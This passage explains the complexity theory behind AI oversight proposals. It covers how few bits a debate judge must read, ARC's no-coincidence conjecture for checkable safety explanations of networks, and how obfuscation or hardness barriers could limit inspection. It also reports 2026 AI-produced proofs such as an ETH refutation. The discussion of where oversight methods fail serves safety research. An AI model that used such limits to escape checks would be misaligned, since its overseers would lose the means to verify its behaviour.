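But the judge doesn't have to do the lookup. Most of the judge's work can be done by a multiplexer, a circuit that picks one bit out of a list by its address. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination*, give the size of the best multiplexer as 2*n* gates plus a term of order √*n*. Roughly, each bit needs one gate that blocks it unless the address selects it, and another that merges it with its neighbours. The remaining steps, such as checking that Bob has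 named two different words, take a few hundred gates, and the whole circuit has fewer than 2²¹. So after step 3 Alice writes out the value of every gate, Bob uses 21 bits to point to one, and the judge reads those bits and three more, for a total of 24 instead of 38.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this in general. If a circuit with *m* gates can carry out the judge's rule, then it is enough for the judge to read log *m* + 3 bits, however many the original rule required.

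This leads to their main theorem, that the functions with a DQC of at most a constant times log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the algorithm may use an advice string of polynomial length, which can differ for each *n* but must be the same for all questions of length *n*. The advice is necessary because the definition of DQC allows a different rule H for each *n* and doesn't require that a program be able to find these rules.

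One direction of the proof starts from the debate theorem, by which every PSPACE problem has a debate with a polynomial-time judge. A circuit with at most *n*ᶜ gates, for some constant *c*, can therefore compute the judge's decision. Cross-examining that circuit takes *c* log *n* + 3 bits.

In the other direction, suppose that a judge reads at most *a* log *n* bits. There are then fewer than *n*ᵃ places to look, so the advice can be a table of polynomial length that lists which place comes next after each possible series of answers. The transcript may still be extremely long, but the debaters can skip any round that the judge never reads. The honest debater pretends that the opponent wrote 0 in each skipped round and keeps the old strategy, which still wins because it beats every opponent, including one who writes 0 in those rounds. At most *n*ᵃ rounds remain, which is a polynomial number.

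Whenever a debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle a question, a judge who reads very little can settle it too. For a million-bit input, about 20 queries is only the minimum, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues are too optimistic when they conclude that this is enough regardless of how complex the problem is. Cross-examination takes 43 bits if the judge's circuit has *n*² gates, and 103 if it has *n*⁵. These numbers are still small, and the judge only has to copy an address, find two others next to it in the plan of the circuit, and apply one gate.

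The assumptions are a bigger problem than the constant. Alice can write out the judge's gates only if everyone knows the circuit, and nobody has a circuit that describes how a lawyer reads a contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is opaque or must consult human values, or when the debaters have limited computing power. They also ask whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

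### Coin tosses barely help

Tossing coins can only slightly reduce how much a debate judge has to read, though in other areas of complexity theory it can sometimes reduce a judge's reading a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a judge who chooses at random where to look and has to reach the verdict of a fixed rule H with probability at least 2/3. If *f* depends on all *n* of its bits, this judge still has to read at least log *n* − 3 of them, about 17 for a million-bit question.

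The proof of this uses, for each position *i*, two questions that differ only in bit *i* and have different answers. Alice plays as she honestly would on the question whose answer is yes, and Bob plays as he honestly would on the other. The resulting transcript fits both questions, because on each of them the debater who is right has played correctly. The judge can therefore tell which question it is only by reading bit *i*.

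A judge who tosses no coins and reads fewer than log *n* − 3 bits has fewer than *n*/8 positions it could ever read. For at least 7/8 of the positions, the judge therefore never reads the decisive bit and gives both questions the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Over all the pairs, at least 7/16 of the answers (about 44%) are wrong. A judge who tosses coins is a random mixture of judges who do not, so its average error is also at least 7/16, which is above the limit of 1/3.

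A bound also holds in the opposite direction. If a coin-tossing judge needs *q* bits, a judge without coins needs at most *q* + log(2*k* + *n*) + 10, where 2*k* is the length of the transcript and *n* is the length of the question. The second judge takes a majority vote over many fixed versions of the first, and the debaters use cross-examination to check the count. For a million-bit question and an equally long transcript, tossing coins reduces the number of bits needed by at most 31.

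These results hold only for this definition of a randomised judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to define other kinds of randomised debate that would still be convincing.

### Six bits above the minimum

The bound DQC(*f*) ≤ log(size) + 3 also limits what anyone can easily prove about the failure of debate. Suppose that a theorist finds a function whose DQC is at least log *n* + 6. Then:

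log n + 6 ≤ DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3

log(size) ≥ log n + 3

size ≥ 8n

So every circuit for the function needs at least 8*n* gates. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this in February 2026, they gave the record lower bound for an explicit function as about 5*n*, so the theorist would have beaten the record without examining any circuits.

They state the result for functions in NP and also for functions in P. The version for NP covers more, since every function in P is also in NP, and even in NP nobody had found a function that needs 8*n* gates. In April 2026, Carmosino and colleagues still wrote in *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* that researchers could not identify one that needs 10*n*. The version for P matters more for oversight, because an AI can compute any function in P if the polynomial is not too large.

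The record depends on which gates a circuit may use. Carmosino, Dang and Jackman (2026), in *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds*, give it as about 5*n* for circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates, and as 3.1*n* if every kind of two-input gate is allowed. The odd-or-even question shows the difference. It needs *n* − 1 gates if exclusive-or is available and exactly 3(*n* − 1) if it is not, when "not" gates are free. In cross-examination, the judge can check any two-input gate, so a DQC bound limits circuits of every kind. The right comparison is therefore with 3.1*n*, and a slightly weaker result would already have been enough:

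| Lower bound on DQC | Gates it forces | Record it would have beaten before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| log n + 4 | 2n | none |
| log n + 5 | 4n | 3.1n, for all two-input gates |
| log n + 6 | 8n | also 5n, for "and", "or" and "not" |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues see two possibilities. Every efficiently computable function may have an extremely low DQC, in which case there is no failure of this kind to find. Or some function may have a higher DQC, and proving this would give a new circuit lower bound. They find the second possibility exciting because a game about reading bits might be easier to analyse than circuits, but they warn that proving good lower bounds on DQC may run into the same obstacles as proving circuit lower bounds.

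### The threshold since November 2026

In November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, a proof Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. As a step in that proof, the model proved that element distinctness needs more than any fixed multiple of *n* gates. A DQC bound of log *n* + 6 would therefore no longer set a record for long inputs.

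To find the new threshold, we need the bound in numbers. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, states it for lists of 2ʷ words with 2*w* bits each, so that *n* = 2*w* × 2ʷ. For large *w*, every circuit of two-input gates needs more than *n*(*w* to the power η, minus 3)/4 gates, where η is some positive constant. For such lists *w* is close to log *n*, so the number of gates is of the order of *n* times (log *n*) to the power η. Taking the logarithm and adding 3, as in the inequality above, gives the DQC bound that would now be needed for a new record:

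log n + η log log n + 1, approximately.

The term log log *n* grows very slowly: it is about 4.3 when *n* is a million and doubles only when *n* reaches about 10¹²⁰. Nobody knows the value of η, because the proof shows only that a positive one exists. If η were 1/10, for example, the new bound would exceed 3.1*n* only when *w* is above about 750 billion, which means lists of more than 2 to the power 750 billion words. So the threshold has moved in theory, but the new theorem may not require more gates than the old ones for inputs of realistic length.

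The new circuit bound does not show that a judge must ask many questions in a debate about element distinctness. If *f* has a small circuit, a debate that cross-examines the circuit needs only a few questions from the judge. But this is only one way to debate *f*, so even if every circuit for *f* is large, another kind of debate may need few questions.

Element distinctness has a better debate, the one about two equal words. Its judge needs a circuit of only about 2*n* gates, however long the list is. With Bob's pointer rounded up to a whole number of bits, the DQC stays below log *n* + 6 for all large *n*, even though a circuit that solves the problem without debaters needs more and more gates per input bit as *n* grows, and eventually far more than 8*n* in total. An attempt to prove November's theorem through DQC would therefore have failed.

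The same is true for every problem in L, the class for logarithmic memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their lemma and the size of the multiplexer. By the halving argument of the previous section, each problem in L has a debate of about (log *n*)² bits, after which the judge checks one bit of the question. The judge's circuit needs one multiplexer and very few other gates compared with *n*. For large *n* it has barely more than 2*n* gates, so the DQC stays below log *n* + 6. The argument also works for algorithms that use memory up to *n* to the power 0.49, since the debate then has about *n* to the power 0.98 bits.

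So proving that some function in P has a DQC of at least log *n* + 6, for arbitrarily long questions, would also prove that this function is not in L. That would settle the open question of whether P = L, which November's theorem has not made any easier. The old threshold is still a barrier, but now because of this open question rather than the circuit record.

### Most functions need almost every bit

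Still, almost all functions have a DQC close to *n*, and counting is enough to prove it, as with circuits. The count does not appear in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper, but it relies only on their result that the debaters can trim the transcript to 2ʳ rounds.

1. After trimming, the transcript has at most 2ʳ⁺¹ bits. Together with the question, this gives the judge N = *n* + 2ʳ⁺¹ places to look.
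2. The judge's rule is a branching plan with fewer than 2ʳ points at which the judge reads a bit, and at most 2ʳ endings. There are N options for each reading point and two for each ending (yes or no). So the number of different rules is at most 2 to the power 2ʳ(log N + 1).
3. Each rule decides at most one function, but there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ functions on *n* bits.
4. Set *r* = *n* − log *n*, so that 2ʳ = 2ⁿ/*n*. Then log N is about *n* − log *n* + 1, and the exponent in step 2 is about (2ⁿ/*n*)(*n* − log *n* + 2). This falls short of 2ⁿ by about (2ⁿ/*n*)(log *n* − 2). Since these numbers are exponents of 2, there are far too few rules when *n* is large: for each rule there are about 2 to the power (2ⁿ/*n*)(log *n* − 2) functions.

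Almost all functions therefore have a DQC above *n* − log *n*. For questions of 100 bits, fewer than one function in 2^(10²⁹) lets the judge read only 93 bits or fewer. For questions of a million bits, the judge nearly always has to read more than 999,980 bits, compared with 24 for the list of distinct words.

Cross-examination comes within a few bits of this limit. Shannon showed in 1949 that most functions need about 2ⁿ/*n* gates, which is close to the most any function needs (Carmosino and colleagues recall this result in their paper on convergent gate elimination). The logarithm of 2ⁿ/*n* is *n* − log *n*, and the judge reads about three bits more than that.

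So debate with a judge who reads little fails on nearly every function, and the proof needs no unproved assumptions. But a typical function of 100 bits is a table of 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated answers, which nobody could write down and no AI could compute. We can single out one such function, such as the first in alphabetical order whose DQC is above *n* − log *n*. The obvious way to compute it, searching through all the tables and all the judge's rules, takes exponential memory. No algorithm can compute it with polynomial memory, because its DQC is far more than a constant times log *n*, which puts it outside PSPACE. The barrier concerns the functions in P and NP, where an AI might know the answer or be able to justify it. Nobody has proved that the judge needs six bits more than the minimum for any of these functions.

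## Why refuting the existence of checkable explanations would prove NP ≠ coNP

A judge could check a single written explanation of why an AI behaves safely instead of listening to a debate. Suppose a developer claims that no input makes a neural network do something catastrophic. One bad input would disprove the claim, but nobody can try every input, and random tests can miss a rare failure. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, Alignment Research Center, February 2025) states a conjecture about when such claims have explanations that a program can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain the behaviour of neural networks through their internal structure, well enough to estimate the risk of rare failures. People would not have to understand the explanations, as long as a program could use them.

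Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, but refuting it would almost certainly require proving that NP ≠ coNP.

### A conjecture about coincidences

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for anything else. If 11% of the digits were 3s, they would expect to find an explanation, though it might be a convincing argument that falls short of a proof.

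To make this precise, ARC uses reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit can also run backwards. For a reversible circuit C with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, let P(C) be the following property (which has nothing to do with the class P): no input that ends in *n* zeros gives an output that ends in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time judge V, who reads C and an advice string π, such that:

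- for every C that has the property, there is a π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

The advice string is the explanation, and it can differ for every circuit. ARC's suggested example of a random circuit has *n*² layers of *n* gates. Each gate takes three randomly assigned wires and applies one of the 8! = 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

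The property is extremely unlikely to hold by chance. If we treat the circuit as a random permutation of all strings of 3*n* bits, the estimate goes as follows:

1. An input that ends in *n* zeros has 2*n* free bits, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs.
2. Each of them gives an output ending in *n* zeros with probability 1/2ⁿ.
3. These events are approximately independent, so the probability that none of them happens is about (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ).
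4. Since (1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2ⁿ) is close to 1/e, the result is about (1/e)^(2ⁿ), which is e^(−2ⁿ).

For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about 1,024 of them should break the property. The probability that none does is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For *n* = 1, exactly one permutation in 70 has the property, which is more than 1%, so the conjecture only makes sense for larger *n*.

Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the *n* zeros become *n* ones. For *n* = 20, there are fewer than 2^240,000 circuits of the kind ARC describes, and a random permutation has the property with probability of about 1 in 2^1,500,000. Chance alone should therefore not produce even one circuit with the property. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a structure that can be described in a short explanation.

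ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But a judge could test this on a few random inputs without any explanation, and many random circuits of this kind are constant. Sampling does not work for the final property, because in a typical random circuit only about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in *n* zeros violates it. For *n* = 100, a judge would practically never find one.

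### If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true

Whether a circuit has the property is a coNP question, because a single bad input proves that it does not. If NP = coNP, every circuit with the property also has a short proof that it does. Let V be a judge who accepts exactly these proofs. V then accepts some explanation for every circuit with the property, which satisfies the first condition, and no explanation for any other circuit. The second condition therefore also holds if at most 1% of random circuits have the property.

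A refutation must therefore either prove NP ≠ coNP or show that more than 1% of random circuits have the property. Proving NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, the judge could solve every NP problem alone and, by swapping its yes and no answers, every coNP problem too, so NP and coNP would be the same class.

If the property turned out to be common, the conjecture would fail for the uninteresting reason that V has to accept every circuit with the property and there would be too many of them. ARC's researchers say they would then abandon this version, since the property would no longer be a coincidence. But Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, point out that the property is rare, based on a result by Gay and colleagues. That paper, *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*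 (2025), proves that "brickwork" circuits, whose random gates are arranged in a fixed pattern like bricks in a wall, give almost independent outputs for any two inputs after only *n* layers, up to logarithmic factors.

The number of bad inputs has a mean of about 2ⁿ and, because the pairs are nearly independent, a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that there are no bad inputs is at most the variance divided by the square of the mean, or about 1/2ⁿ, which is below 1% from *n* = 7 onwards. This bound is much weaker than e^(−2ⁿ), but it is enough for the argument and does not treat the circuit as a random permutation. For brickwork circuits, any refutation of the conjecture would therefore prove NP ≠ coNP, which nobody has done.

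ARC's example assigns wires at random instead of in a fixed pattern. *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) proves a similar theorem for random three-bit gates, where about *n*² gates are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. ARC's circuits have *n*³ gates, arranged in layers. The theorem may not cover this arrangement exactly, but the layers are unlikely to make the property common.

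### What the one per cent changes

A stricter judge, who never accepts a circuit without the property, exists if and only if NP = coNP. The argument above shows that such a judge exists if NP = coNP. The converse holds because the property is coNP-hard, meaning that a method for proving it would also work for every other coNP problem, including unsatisfiability.

To see why, take a formula F with *n* variables, and build a circuit whose 3*n* bits form three blocks *u*, *v* and *w* of *n* bits each. The circuit treats *u* as a setting of the variables:

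- If *u* makes F true, the circuit changes nothing.
- If *u* makes F false, the circuit flips every bit of *w*.

The circuit is reversible because running it twice restores the input. If an input ends in *n* zeros, then *w* is all zeros, and it stays all zeros exactly when *u* makes F true. So the circuit has the property if and only if no setting makes F true, meaning F is unsatisfiable. A footnote in the Alignment Research Center's post mistakenly gives the condition as "satisfiable".

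For example, the formula "(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x)" from the first section is unsatisfiable. Its circuit has six bits and always flips the last two, so 00 always becomes 11 and the property holds. The formula "x or y" is satisfiable, and its circuit leaves the two zeros unchanged when x is true, so the property fails. A short proof that such a circuit has the property is therefore a short proof that its formula is unsatisfiable.

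Like most complexity theorists, ARC's researchers believe that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that the strict judge does not exist. They still think the conjecture is plausible, because the lenient judge only has to detect that a circuit is not typical. Consider a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n*. When the input ends in *n* zeros, only *n* of the scrambled bits are free. That leaves 2ⁿ cases, each of which violates the property with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. A strict judge would need explanations for exactly the 37% of these circuits that have the property. The lenient judge can accept all these circuits because *n* bits never change, which almost never happens in a random circuit.

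### Why both sides may lack a proof

The conjecture may not be provable either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that, if it is true, it is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. ARC still considers it realistic to find a specific judge V that probably meets both conditions, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

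One reader of the post argued that nobody can ever prove a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits that have the property but no short explanation. Knowing that they all have the property requires a proof. Since this proof has a fixed length, it could, with small changes, serve as the short explanation for every circuit in the family. ARC replied that this argument rules out only refutations that exhibit the circuits. A theorist might still show that every judge misses some circuit without identifying it.

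Other readers doubted the principle itself. Some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and some patterns among numbers hold for a very large number of cases before they fail, so some circuits might also have the property without a short explanation. ARC answers that an explanation can be weaker than a proof, and that the principle concerns only coincidences too unlikely to occur anywhere by chance. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of some property, about ten will have it, which needs no explanation. With *n* = 20, however, there are far too few circuits for even one to have the property by chance.

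This reply answers the objection only if the estimate for random permutations is a good guide to circuits, which is close to what the doubters dispute. ARC has some experimental evidence. It generated small random circuits that have the property and found that each had an obvious structure that explained the property. But ARC acknowledges that this leaves the question open for large circuits, which are the ones the conjecture concerns.

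Even if the explanations exist, it may be unclear which facts about a neural network they should cover. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* introduces a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. He objects, among other things, that some phenomena in a network cannot and should not be explained, and that it is hard to say which ones.

### A stronger version, and one for neural networks

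A reader also asked why the conjecture says 99%. In March 2025, De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* showed that, under an extra assumption, the judge's error can be made as small as one likes. A circuit is a *false alarm* if it lacks the property but V accepts some explanation for it. That explanation and a bad input together form a short proof that the circuit is a false alarm. Because the property is coNP-hard, an efficient program *f* can turn any circuit C into a circuit *f*(C) that lacks the property exactly when C is a false alarm.

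The improved judge accepts C only with explanations for both C and *f*(C). If C has the property, it is not a false alarm, so *f*(C) also has the property and both explanations exist. If C is a false alarm, *f*(C) lacks the property, and V may reject it. We must also assume that V rejects *f*(C) for at least a fixed fraction δ of the false alarms, and that a suitable *f* exists in every later round. Each round then multiplies the error by at most 1 − δ.

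If δ is 1/10, reducing the error from 1% to one in a million takes 88 rounds, and each round makes the judge slower. If *f* can square the size of a circuit, the exponent in the bound on the judge's running time doubles in every round, and 88 doublings multiply it by about 3 × 10²⁶. The time is still polynomial, though no computer could run such a judge. The slowdown is also why the argument does not lead to NP = coNP, because removing the last false alarms would take more and more rounds, and no single polynomial would bound the time.

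De Bona thinks the conjecture is probably false, but notes that this should be hard to prove because a refutation would imply NP ≠ coNP. An ARC researcher replied that the stronger version also seems plausible, but saw no reason why the extra assumption should be true. De Bona admits that it is optimistic to expect *f* to stay equally fast in every round. The result therefore gives sceptics a stronger claim to refute, but no way to avoid having to prove NP ≠ coNP.

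In October 2025, Dunbar and Aaronson took a first step from circuits to neural networks. They looked for random networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, as they are in random reversible circuits. Whether this happens depends on the activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its total input. With ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the outputs become more alike with every layer, while with tanh, an S-shaped function, they usually become less alike. In general, the outputs of a wide, deep network become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU meets this condition if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output.

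For such networks, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property, which is that no input from a given set makes all the outputs negative. Their analysis relies on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width must grow exponentially with the depth. It also concerns networks before training, but the ones that need oversight are trained.

A refutation of the conjecture would show that every judge who meets the 99% condition misses some circuits with the property. The missed circuits could still be very rare, and training might never produce one, so Dunbar and Aaronson go too far when they write that, if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models.

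The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made limited progress on finding explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later, personal account from ARC, says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

### The same barrier in cryptography

One of ARC's worries is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. Studying the weights of an obfuscated network would be hopeless in the worst case. This would not refute the conjecture, because the explanation could consist of the original circuit, the reason it has the property, and the coin tosses that the obfuscator used. The judge would then repeat the obfuscation and compare the result with the finished circuit. So a short explanation exists, but an outsider who sees only the finished circuit may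 have no efficient way to find it. ARC therefore wants to watch the training process and record structure as it forms.

Whether obfuscation is possible depends on what it has to achieve. Barak and colleagues gave two definitions in 2001. Under the stronger one, the rewritten program must reveal only what one could learn by running it. They proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that this is impossible for programs in general.

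The proof uses two programs that are published together. The first outputs a secret string β if its input is another secret string α, and only zeros otherwise. The second takes a program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only run the two programs on chosen inputs has practically no chance of guessing α, so they will almost certainly see only zeros. But someone who has the code, however scrambled, can give the first program to the second as input and get a 1. The code therefore always reveals something that running the programs does not. With more work, Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one.

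The weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that if two circuits of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated circuit came from. Barak and colleagues observed that this is possible if P = NP. The obfuscator finds the smallest circuit that computes the same function as the original, taking the alphabetically first if there are several. Two circuits that compute the same function therefore produce the same obfuscated circuit, which gives no clue to which one it came from.

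This search normally takes far too long, but it can be broken into questions of the form "is there a circuit of this size that begins with these symbols and agrees with the original on all inputs?" Each question has a "there exists" followed by a "for all", like a debate with two moves, and if P = NP the judge can answer it without debaters. The obfuscator can then find the whole circuit in polynomial time by asking about one symbol at a time. A proof that indistinguishability obfuscation is impossible would therefore prove P ≠ NP. This argument does not apply to the stronger definition, which nobody could meet even if P = NP.

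A hardness assumption also allows a negative result about the weaker kind of obfuscation, indistinguishability obfuscation. In *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Lu, Mazor and colleagues assume that some NP problem has no efficient algorithm, even a randomized one that may occasionally be wrong. They prove that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation must then enlarge some circuits with *s* gates by at least a constant times *s*/log *s* gates. For a million gates, that is about 50,000 times the constant. The theorem needs the assumption because, if it is false, there is an obfuscator that adds no gates.

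## How hard the underlying open problems are, and what was proved in late 2026

The barriers in the previous sections last only as long as the open problems behind them remain unsolved. For example, refuting the no-coincidence conjecture requires a proof that NP ≠ coNP, so finding such a proof would remove that barrier. But P versus NP has been open since 1971, partly because three obstacles, called relativization, natural proofs and algebrization, each rule out a large family of proof methods. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several related questions, some of them almost as old, but did not separate P, NP, coNP or PSPACE from one another.

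### Relativization

The proofs of the hierarchy theorems use diagonalization, in which a machine simulates each fast program and gives the opposite answer. This argument relativizes, meaning that it still works if every machine can query the same oracle, because the simulator can pass on the program's queries. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay showed that no relativizing proof can settle P versus NP, by describing one oracle that makes the two classes equal and another that makes them different.

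The oracle that makes P, NP, coNP and PSPACE equal answers whether Alice can win a given formula game. A polynomial-time machine with this oracle can decide every problem in PSPACE. Giving the machine short proofs to check doesn't let it decide anything more, because a machine with polynomial memory can try every proof in turn and work out the oracle's answers itself. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP, NP ≠ coNP or P ≠ PSPACE would also have to hold with this oracle, where all three statements are false, so no such proof exists.

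The oracle that makes P and NP different answers yes to at most one string of each length. The problem is to decide whether it answers yes to any *n*-bit string. If it does, that string is a short proof. To defeat a program that makes at most *n*² queries, we choose a large *n*, run the program and answer no to every query. If the program concludes that there is no such string, we make the oracle answer yes to one that the program did not query. Many are left, since for *n* = 100 the program has queried at most 10,000 of about 10³⁰ strings. If the program concludes that there is such a string, we make the oracle answer no to every *n*-bit string. Either way, the program is wrong. Repeating this at a new length for each program gives an oracle with which P ≠ NP, so no relativizing proof can show P = NP either.

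Gasarch, who wrote a doctoral thesis on oracles, writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that researchers want such results so that they know existing techniques will fail and look for new ones.

### Natural proofs

In the 1980s researchers turned to circuits, because a proof that examines individual gates need not relativize. They soon proved strong bounds for weak kinds of circuit. For example, a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs a huge number of gates to answer the odd-or-even question, even if each "and" or "or" gate can take any number of inputs. The proof shows that suitably fixing most of the input bits makes the output of any small circuit of this kind constant, whereas the answer to the odd-or-even question still depends on every free bit.

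Razborov and Rudich noticed in 1994 that nearly all such proofs have the same form. Each relies on a property of functions that meets three conditions:

- no function with a small circuit has the property;
- a random function has it with noticeable probability;
- a program can test for it, given the function's full table of 2ⁿ answers, in time polynomial in the length of the table.

In the odd-or-even proof, the property is that no way of fixing most of the bits makes the function constant. Razborov and Rudich called these proofs natural. They showed that a natural proof cannot give a superpolynomial lower bound for general circuits if secure pseudorandom functions exist. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit and a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently tell its answers from random ones. The argument is short:

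1. Suppose that breaking a pseudorandom function with a *k*-bit key takes at least 2 to the power *k*^ε steps, for some constant ε > 0. Choose *k* = *n*^(2/ε). The circuit still has polynomially many gates, and breaking it takes at least 2 to the power *n*² steps.
2. The function has a small circuit, so it lacks the property, whatever the key.
3. A random function has the property with noticeable probability.
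4. Testing for the property takes 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c*. The test therefore distinguishes the pseudorandom function from a random one in far fewer than 2 to the power *n*² steps, which contradicts step 1.

A natural proof that some function needs large circuits would therefore also give a way to break codes. Unlike relativization, this obstacle depends on an assumption that most cryptographers accept but no one has proved.

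Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier. A random function almost never disagrees with every fast program on the input chosen for that program, so the largeness condition fails. Theorists thus had diagonalization, which relativized, and another method that was natural, and neither could separate P from NP.

### Algebrization

The proof of IP = PSPACE, which turns logic into arithmetic, does not relativize. Researchers combined this technique with diagonalization to prove some lower bounds that avoid both earlier obstacles. In 2008 Aaronson and Wigderson showed that this combination is not enough to resolve P versus NP.

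An extended oracle is a polynomial that agrees with the original oracle on 0 and 1 but also accepts other numbers. For instance, if the oracle computes "x or y", the polynomial is x + y − xy, which gives −1 for x = 2 and y = 3. A separation algebrizes if it still holds when the class claimed to be larger gets the extended oracle and the other class gets the original one.

A machine with polynomial memory can compute the extension of the oracle for formula games by adding up the terms of the polynomial one at a time, so every problem in NP with the extended oracle lies in PSPACE. A polynomial-time machine with the original oracle can decide everything in PSPACE. NP with the extended oracle is therefore no larger than P with the original one, so a proof of P ≠ NP cannot algebrize. Aaronson and Wigderson also found an oracle that rules out algebrizing proofs of P = NP.

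### The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with at most three variables in each bracket. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. ETH is a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which only rules out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT.

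OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic then released its own proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time. For brackets of any fixed size, OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying settings in about

2^(C *n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps,

where C is a constant. For large enough *n*, the exponent is below *cn* for every *c* > 0, so ETH is false. The version that OpenAI proved in Lean has (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, as Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains, and this is also enough. Impagliazzo called the first version he received completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. A month later Mazor and Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages, which Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation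 of ETH*, describes.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, illustrate one form of the algorithm with a formula that has five satisfying settings:

(x or y) and (y or z).

If the brackets had no variable in common, we could count the settings that make each one true and multiply the counts. To separate them, we replace y in the second bracket with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is a number we can choose. We then write each "a or b" as a + b − ab and multiply the two brackets. Adding up the results for all eight settings gives 5 − 2T.

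At T = 0 this is the original count. At T = 1 the second bracket becomes "z or z", so the formula splits. There are three good settings of x and y and one of z, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. A straight line with value 3 and slope −2 at T = 1 must have value 5 at T = 0, so the value and slope at the point where the formula splits give us the original count. Real formulas give curves of much higher degree, so the algorithm has to compute many slopes and higher derivatives, at several values of T where the formula almost splits into small groups. OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

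None of this makes any formula that fits into a computer easier to solve, because the algorithm still tries every setting of the variables. Szeider calculated how large a formula must be before the algorithm does anything else. For the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper, the formula must have at least 2^(10¹⁰) variables. For the faster version in the appendix, it must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the bracketed parts of the formula). Even this smaller number has more than 39,000 digits, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

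Dias and Lima asked at what input size the proved running time first falls below 2ⁿ. That size is larger still. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of *n*, the variables and clauses together must number more than 2 to the power of a billion. Between the two thresholds, the algorithm no longer tries every setting, but nobody has proved that it is any faster than trying them all. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical satisfiability programs use.

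Even in theory, the algorithm speeds up only some NP problems. A problem with *n* unknowns benefits if it translates into a formula with about *n* variables, as the independent-set problem does. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems whose solution must be a connected part of a network. Their natural translation needs about *n* log *n* variables, which makes the exponent in the bound about *n* √log *n* log log *n*, worse than *n*. The travelling salesman problem gains nothing for a similar reason, and the best algorithm still takes about 2ⁿ steps.

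The new algorithms do not refute an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. It allows brackets of any size and measures a formula by its length L in bits. As *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, no algorithm decides satisfiability in 2 to the power L^(1−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms divide the exponent by less than √log *n*, which is much less than any fixed power of *n*, so *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) still regards the hypothesis as plausible.

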